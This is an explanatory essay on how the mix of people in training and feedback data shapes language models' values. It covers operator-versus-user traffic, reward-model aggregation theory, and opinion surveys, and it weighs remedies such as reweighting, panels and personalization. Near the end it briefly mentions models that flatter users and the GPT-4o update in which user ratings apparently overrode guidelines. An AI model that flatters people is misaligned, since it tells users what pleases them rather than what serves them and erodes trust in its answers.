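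Feedback taken from follow-up messages has a different bias, because it comes only from people who continue the conversation. When people wrote a blog post or an article with Claude in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. People who delegate a whole task may still show what they think of the result by keeping or deleting it, but they give the model far fewer corrections to learn from.

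Men and women may give different amounts of feedback. Anthropic linked the usage data of about 9,700 people, 12 percent of them women, to their survey answers. The women handed over whole tasks less often than men in similar occupations and worked more iteratively, so each woman may give more follow-up feedback. Men would still give most of it if the sample resembled Claude's users, but it may not, because Anthropic excluded infrequent users and people chose whether to answer. The sample also differed greatly from the US workforce, since about 30 percent worked in computing, compared with 4 percent nationally.

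### Operators' instructions and automated calls

Prompts in application traffic often contain more words from the operator than from the end user. If a shop's customer-service bot adds 1,500 tokens of instructions to every request and a customer types 30 tokens about a late parcel, the customer has written about 2 percent of the request. The operator's instructions may set the tone, forbid some subjects and specify what the model should offer before a refund.

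Automation reduces the end user's part further. In October 2026, input made up 99 percent of the tokens from agentic keys on OpenRouter, and software sends much of that input automatically. Agentic conversations there average 112 turns, compared with 6 for human ones. The person who started the task may have written only the first of those turns.

Some API traffic has no end user in the ordinary sense. Anthropic found that automated sales outreach, including drafting cold emails, and automated trading and market monitoring each at least doubled their share of its API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. The person most affected by a cold email is its recipient, who did not use the model.

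What a model learns from such traffic depends on how raters judge the responses. Suppose an airline tells its bot to offer a voucher first, and a passenger asks for a refund. A rater who considers only the passenger's message will probably prefer a response that explains how to get the refund, while one who judges whether the response follows the whole prompt will prefer a response that offers the voucher first. If a provider trains on many prompts like this one and rewards obedience to the whole prompt, the model will learn to favour operators over end users when their interests conflict.

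Providers may want some of this deference, since companies can't build reliable products on a model that ignores their instructions. Operators also have good reason to know what their users like, because users who dislike a product can often leave. The operator of a travel app may tell a model to keep its answers short because thousands of users complained about long ones. An operator's instructions can therefore summarize what users want, although the operator chooses what to include and can add its own wishes.

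The distinction between operator and user also disappears in some agentic traffic. A programmer who runs a coding agent with a personal API key is both the operator and the end user, and may have written the instructions as well as the request. OpenRouter's agentic traffic presumably includes many such programmers, alongside companies that serve millions of customers. Its figures show that automated text dominates its traffic by volume, but because they don't separate these two groups, they don't show how often an operator's wishes conflict with a user's.

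The same problem may distort the data on tasks and languages. OpenRouter's classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or roughly 250 tokens. Programming requests often exceed 20,000 tokens, so the classifier reads about 1 percent of such a request. In an application, the prompt usually begins with the operator's instructions. If the classifier receives those first, it may label the product instead of the user's question, and a student's request to a coding assistant for help with a break-up would count as programming. English accounts for about 83 percent of OpenRouter's tokens by detected prompt language, but some of that share could come from prompts in which English instructions precede messages in other languages.

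### How developers can correct the mix

A developer can adjust the mix that its filters produce by removing near-duplicates, capping each customer's contribution, giving some groups more weight, or paying people to write prompts for neglected uses.

Weighting is the most direct of these. In the invented example with three groups, free-tier developers permit training on 90 percent of their traffic and enterprises on 2 percent. To restore each group's share of the original traffic, the provider would have to weight enterprise requests 45 times as heavily as free-tier requests (0.90 / 0.02). That would correct the totals, but the few enterprises that share data may differ from the rest. If most of them were marketing agencies, the provider would be giving the extra weight mainly to marketing requests and would still know little about how banks or hospitals use the model.

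Providers can avoid that problem by buying data, if they know what is missing. Enterprises pay for a lot of use, so a provider has a strong commercial reason to commission examples of the work that enterprise contracts keep out of its training data. It has less reason to do this for uses that bring in little money. Thai accounts for about 1 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, so a provider would have to decide that such a small market justified paying for data to improve tutoring in Thai. Purchased data may therefore help enterprises more than other groups that the filters exclude.

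Developers have sometimes made such corrections, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT and Meta did for its character chatbots. Much less is known about current frontier models. OpenAI tests new models on requests that existing ones handle badly, so it probably doesn't train only on the most common requests. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the caps or weights it applies to user data, or which uses it pays people to cover. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that developers train on the raw mix of traffic or that they correct it to represent all their users.

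Outside researchers can't check this with the data they have. A handful of companies hold the real usage data, and public collections of conversations lean toward casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). In a pilot, three outside groups designed studies of how people use Claude, and Anthropic collected the data with a tool that reports only aggregate results. Researchers could use the same arrangement to compare the mix of tasks, countries and plans in a training set with the mix in live traffic, without seeing anyone's conversations.

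## Whose values result: theory and surveys

The mix of people in the training data affects a model's values only where they want different things. If everyone prefers the same fix for a broken function, it doesn't matter who supplies the comparisons. When groups disagree, the reward model still gives each response a single score, which depends partly on how many comparisons each group supplied.

### One score for two groups

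Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether to punish a child for lying, and the model could give answer A or answer B. People in group 1 pick A 60 percent of the time, and people in group 2 pick it 10 percent of the time. If group 1 supplies 70 percent of the comparisons and group 2 supplies 30 percent, A's win rate is:

(0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.45

B wins more often, so the reward model gives B the higher score. If group 1 supplies 90 percent of the comparisons, A's win rate rises to 55 percent and the reward model gives A the higher score, even though nobody in either group has changed their mind. The switch could happen just because an application popular with group 1 began sharing its data.

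At 55 percent, the two scores differ by only about 0.2, but the next stage of training can magnify the difference. That stage rewards a high score and penalizes moving away from the starting model. The best trade-off between the two multiplies the odds of giving A by exp(0.2/w), where w is the weight of the penalty. If w is 0.1, this factor is about 7.4, so a model that began by giving each answer half of the time would end up giving A about 88 percent of the time, including to people in group 2.

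Win rates also leave out how strong the preferences are. One measure of strength is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of picking A to the chance of picking B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this equals the score a group would give A minus the score it would give B. Group 1's log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and group 2's are ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.20.

| Group 1's share of comparisons | A's win rate | Reward model favours | Average log-odds for A | Average strength favours |
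|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | B | −0.38 | B |
| 82% | 51% | A | −0.06 | B |
| 90% | 55% | A | +0.15 | A |

With group 1 at 82 percent, the reward model scores A higher even though people's average preference, measured in log-odds, is for B. The two results differ whenever group 1's share is between 80 and about 84 percent. That range is narrow, and log-odds are an imperfect measure of how strong a preference is, since someone may choose tea over coffee every time without caring much about either. In this example, the groups' shares matter far more than the method of averaging.

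*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that a model trained on the pooled judgments of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining preferences rather than the preferences of society. The same applies to pooled judgments from users.

### More than two answers

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained on data with "hidden context" implicitly ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. Hidden context is anything that affects a person's judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the person's income or religion.

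With three answers, this rule can reject one that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose 60 percent of people rank the answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A:

- A beats B 60 percent of the time and C 60 percent of the time, for an average of 60.
- B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, for an average of 70.
- C beats A 40 percent of the time and never beats B, for an average of 20.

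B gets the highest score. If the developer had never shown anyone C, A would have won, so including an answer that nobody ranks first changes which of the other two wins. The 60 percent could also make A win if they all falsely claimed to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that preference training inherits such weaknesses from Borda count.

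Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate hidden context with an imaginary AI assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company trains it on customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 percent of customers lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20 percent gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 3.2 points (−0.8 + 4), but responses that mention it lose 80 percent of the comparisons.

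The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real reward models learn from limited data and apply what they learn from one prompt to others, so their rankings may differ from the Borda ranking. The theorem also covers only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them or the behaviour of a model trained on them.

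A reward model that follows Borda count still usually ranks responses by their average benefit if people's departures from the average view are random and follow the same pattern for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has. They don't recommend simply giving extreme preferences more weight, because a model that catered to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

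Other assumptions give a better result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if a single person labels each comparison, preference training selects the answer that beats every other one head to head, when such an answer exists. The assumption is plausible, since OpenAI had only one rater for most of InstructGPT's comparisons. But such an answer may not exist. The same paper cites a proof that as the pool of raters grows, majority preferences become almost certain to form a cycle somewhere, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

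### How much average benefit training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly preference training can serve users on average. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a number β sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. At β = 5, users pick that response 99 percent of the time when the two values differ by 1, and 62 percent of the time when they differ by 0.1.

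Comparisons can hide a large difference in value. For example, one response might be worth 1 to 20% of users and nothing to the other 80%, while every other response is worth 0.1 to the 80% and nothing to the 20%. At β = 5, every response wins about half of its comparisons, so they all look equally good. But the first response is worth 0.2 on average, and each of the others is worth only 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best average value any model could achieve, divided by the average value the trained model achieves, in the worst case. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

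(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method might deliver only 40 percent of the achievable value. Nash learning reaches this limit. It trains a model to give a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat on average.

Training with a reward model can do worse than Nash learning. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the same formula, or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, it is at least about twice that of Nash learning. With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with β. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

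The exponential case depends on which responses people compare. Suppose they mostly see A or B next to C, and hardly ever see A next to B. The reward model learns how A and B do against C, but little about whether people prefer A or B. If the starting model almost never produces C, the penalty keeps C rare, and training favors A or B based on poor evidence. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the related point that the learned scores depend on which comparisons are in the dataset. A provider that collects comparisons through a new product may therefore change its scores even if the product's users have the same tastes as everyone else.

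These results are worst cases, not forecasts. The proofs also treat each prompt separately, so they don't cover what a model carries over from one prompt to another. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion becomes when people compare responses that the starting model tends to produce. Ratings of a live chatbot probably come close to that case, so the most alarming result may not apply to them. Finally, a model can do well on average and still serve one group badly.

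### Opinion polls for models

Surveys can show whether models' answers resemble some groups' views more than others'. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US polls. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. They scored similarity from 0, where the model and the group are at opposite ends of every scale, to 1, where the model spreads its answers exactly as the group does.

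| US group | davinci, without human feedback | text-davinci-003, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model trained on human feedback matched all four groups less well, but the decline was smaller for liberals and high earners. The gap between liberals and conservatives was modest, at 0.04. The larger change was a loss of variety in its answers. text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, while people disagree even within one party.

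Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same across countries. Their GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested one model, from Anthropic, and its answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy. The model gave that answer a probability of about 1 percent. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers still weren't closest to those of people who speak these languages.

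Both studies tested models that are several generations old. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reports that later work has repeatedly found a resemblance to the US and other Western countries. It also warns that models' answers to forced-choice questions can differ from what they write freely and can shift with small changes in wording.

### People's ratings of models

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 models and score the responses. Participants could talk about anything in some conversations, but had to raise a personal value or a controversial subject in others.

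The models' rankings depended on who judged them. One small Llama model fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and a Mistral model rose seven places when only those in Africa were. No model satisfied most people. When Americans chose among four models, even the most popular had only a 45 percent chance of coming first.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that choose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 representative Americans tended to choose better for the country than smaller panels or panels of 100 men did. Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to do even better for the population as a whole, but their choices left non-white people worse off. All the participants spoke English and did paid online work, and they rated models from 2023.

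*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta-funded survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey used 60 prompts about everyday matters such as travel and writing. For each prompt, people chose among four responses, some of which reflected opposing values. For example, one reply to someone grieving might appeal to faith, while another might say that healing takes time.

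People's choices varied widely in all five countries. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. Nearly all responses in English leaned toward secular values and personal autonomy, and away from tradition and security. The range of these responses covered only 41 percent of people's preference scores.

That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. People chose from responses the researchers had written to differ, while the models could write anything, and the main analysis left out cases where people chose an ordinary response from Llama. But the finding that everyday requests divide people is important because it means disagreement about values isn't limited to political questions.

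The best evidence on more recent models comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,434 Americans rated responses on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control, without knowing which model had written them. Scores run from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

| Response | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
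|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

GPT 5.4 had the largest gap, 0.12, which is about half a step on the study's five-point scale. Grok's scores from liberals and conservatives were almost equal because liberals liked it less than they liked the other models, not because conservatives liked it more. The leans varied by issue, and most of the models did better with conservatives on school vouchers. The study covers only the US, and most of these developers have since released newer models.

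*Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 topics and found that the political neutral point of models' answers also shifts with the language of the prompt. The difference between two languages could shrink or reverse from one topic to the next. The differences didn't detectably match the values of each language's speakers, but 16 languages are too few to rule out a match.

### Where a skew comes from

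None of these surveys shows that application traffic caused a skew. A model's answers also depend on the text it learned from before preference training, the example answers it imitated, the raters who judged its responses and the guidelines those raters followed. Durmus and colleagues note that their model learned mostly from English text and had mostly North American raters, but that some of its written principles encouraged it to consider views from outside the US. They couldn't separate the effects of these influences, and the amount of preference training didn't strongly affect whose opinions the model matched.

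A model's resemblance to a group of raters doesn't prove that they shaped its views. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the views of OpenAI's models leaned toward those of groups common among InstructGPT's raters, and poorly matched those of people over 65, who were almost absent from the raters. But they warned against concluding that the raters were responsible, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the data or raters behind its commercial models.

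More recent studies disagree about which stage of training matters most. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven families of open models before and after post-training. In six of them, post-training moved answers about geopolitics toward the developer's country or region. The evidence doesn't fully support the title, because post-training includes synthetic data and written rules as well as human judgments. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different base models kept different values even when the researchers changed the source and amount of preference data. Both findings could be true, because the first study measured finished models' views of countries and the second measured reward models' values.

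A model's values may also come from the people who wrote the example answers it was trained to imitate. The models that Bhatia and colleagues tracked mostly kept the values they had learned by imitation, so a company could train on users' ratings for months and still have a model whose opinions come mainly from those writers.

The liberal lean that GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama share is also hard to attribute to application traffic. Their developers get user data through different products and on different terms, so a cause common to all four, such as text from the internet, is a simpler explanation. But the four companies may also hire similar raters and attract similar users, which could explain the lean too.

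OpenAI stopped using API data by default in March 2023. Comparing its models from before and after that date would not isolate the effect of the policy change, because the comparison would also reflect every other change OpenAI made to their training.

### Does code carry contested values?

A common reply to worries about application traffic is that much of it is code, which involves few contested values. The arithmetic of the two groups supports this reply where the groups agree. If both pick the working repair 95 percent of the time, its win rate is 95 percent whatever share of the comparisons each group supplies.

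The closest evidence is PRISM, in which Kirk and colleagues asked participants which qualities matter in an AI model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness got average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, with fairly little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with much more disagreement. Programmers mostly want correct, useful code, so they may agree with each other more than people who ask about religion do. This is an inference, because PRISM doesn't compare how different groups judge code.

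There are also exceptions. A coding agent has to decide whether to delete files without asking and whether to write a program that collects strangers' personal data. If someone asks for software to rank job applicants, the result may contain a contested idea of merit. People also disagreed over the everyday prompts in Zhang and colleagues' survey, which had seemed harmless too.

The reply is probably right about most ratings of code, but it is less convincing about the prompts. If coding requests fill most of the training set, the model is trained less on questions about grief, politics or family life. Its behaviour on those questions will depend more on earlier training or on whatever carries over from code.

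### Whose preferences should count

Calling a skew a fault requires a standard to measure it against. Suppose 90 percent of an application's users belong to group 1, while the public is split evenly between the two groups. Answer A wins 55 percent of comparisons among the users but would win only 35 percent among the public. A developer's written guidelines might tell the model to present both answers and let the parent decide.

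The case for following actual users is that they know what they want and have to live with the response. If a programmer likes short comments, there is little reason to survey the general public about it. But current users may not include everyone who needs the product, such as the low-income students in the college application example. Kirk and colleagues also point out that users' preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's.

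Counting everyone affected deals with some of these problems, because the recipient of an automated sales email would count as well as the sender. But this standard is hard to apply. Somebody has to decide who is affected and how much each person's interest counts, and most of the people affected will never see the response. Public opinion can also be wrong or prejudiced, so Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a way of finding problems, not as a target for developers to maximise.

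*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution far more easily than thousands of raters' choices. A written principle can also protect a minority that would lose every vote. But someone still has to write the principles, and general ones leave much to interpretation. For example, two people who both want a model to be fair may disagree about affirmative action.

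Stray and colleagues propose a testable principle for political questions. Among the responses that can't gain approval from one side without losing some from the other, the model should give the one with the most equal approval from both sides. A model that represented the public might usually argue for a policy that 80 percent of people support, whereas this rule gives the other 20 percent as much weight as the majority. That seems too generous to a small minority on some questions, and Stray and colleagues accept that people may sometimes prefer a proportional version.

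No single standard fits every request. Users' tastes are a good guide to how a model should edit their essays, but a poor guide to whether it should help them deceive someone. Developers therefore need to choose a standard for each kind of request, and they could choose badly even with perfect data about what everyone wants.

### Reweighting and different voting rules

A developer that wants to match a known population can give some comparisons more weight. To make group 2's 10 percent of comparisons count as half, it would weight each one nine times as heavily. A's win rate would then fall from 55 to 35 percent, and the reward model would favour B.

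Reweighting makes the result noisier. Out of 1,000 comparisons, 900 would have a weight of 1 and 100 a weight of 9. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives 1,800² / 9,000, so the data would be only as reliable as 360 equally weighted comparisons. The developer also has to know which group each person belongs to, which a provider of API access usually doesn't. And reweighting changes which group gets its way, but the other group still gets an answer it mostly dislikes.

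Developers could replace the voting rule instead. Nash learning offers a better guarantee for the average user, but none for any particular group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning a model with groups in proportion to their size. In a population split 70 to 30, that could mean giving the majority's answer 70 percent of the time. This represents the population fairly, but a member of the minority who asks one question will probably get the majority's answer.

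Another option is to detect disagreement before deciding what to do about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each response a range of scores instead of one number. They tested these models on data that mixed judgments about which response was more helpful with judgments about which was less harmful. On prompts designed to trick a model, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25 percent of the time. One of the new models, using the low end of its range, did so 13 percent of the time and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. A developer could also treat a wide range as a sign that users disagree about a response, though it wouldn't show who disagrees or why.

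### Representative panels and public input

A representative panel corrects for who gives feedback, and it doesn't require data about users' identities. The PRISM simulations suggest that the panel should be large, and that developers should check how each group fares as well as the average. But panel members judge requests that other people wrote, so they may misjudge what a particular user needed.

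Panel members also can't choose a response that nobody shows them. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four responses independently, on average only 15 percent of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. When they asked the model for four responses with diverse values at once, the share rose to 60 percent. Models trained on the more varied sets learned people's differing preferences much better, even compared with models trained on responses from 21 different models. Asking for diverse responses takes little extra effort, and it would help with users' comparisons as well as a panel's.

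The public can also help write the guidelines. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, Anthropic turned votes on the online platform Polis into a set of principles and trained a model on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on the company's own principles. But principles that most participants chose would govern the model for everyone, including people who had voted against them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process has no formal guarantees, and suggests borrowing from voting rules that elect several winners, which could reserve some of the principles for large minorities.

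*CALMA* (2025) describes other ways to gather public input. A project called STELA derived rules from communities' reactions to sample conversations. Another study asked people to choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society, and found that this encouraged them to reason about fairness.

Public guidelines would help most with the standard of stated principles. But they would have little effect if the developer gave users' ratings enough weight to override the guidelines. OpenAI's GPT-4o update illustrates this risk.

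### Models that adapt to the user

If people want different things, a model could give them different answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that it should, because every way of combining preferences favours somebody.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a training method that adapts to groups and gives each group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The groups can overlap, so one person can be both a student and a French speaker. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, so it got about 78 percent of the value of its best fixed mix of coffees. The new method reduced the distortion to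 1.08, or about 93 percent of that value.

One test involved choosing among four coffees, which is much simpler than writing an answer, and a second used ratings that an AI model generated. The method also requires knowing people's groups both in training and in use. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, the guarantee does not improve.

A model that adapts to a group can end up stereotyping it. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model to answer as someone from Russia would, it gave a 74 percent probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, but only about 31 percent of Russians had given that answer. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a study of GPT-3 to GPT-4 in which naming a country brought the models' answers closer to its people's values for over 70 percent of countries, but did not remove the bias. A model that adapts to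 people can also tell them whatever flatters them, or do worse, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

On political questions, there may be less to gain from adaptation than you would expect. In Stray and colleagues' study, people approved of responses with a paragraph for each side almost as much as responses that argued only for their own side. Approval was less than 10 percent lower on average, though on abortion it was 26 percent lower among conservatives.

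Adapting answers to users fits the standard of serving actual users better than the standard of counting everyone affected, because someone who receives an automated email gets no more say than before. It is also harder through an API than in a provider's own chat product, because the provider often knows only which company sent the request. The operator would have to pass on details about its users, and some of them would rather get a less personal answer than have their religion or politics sent to another company.
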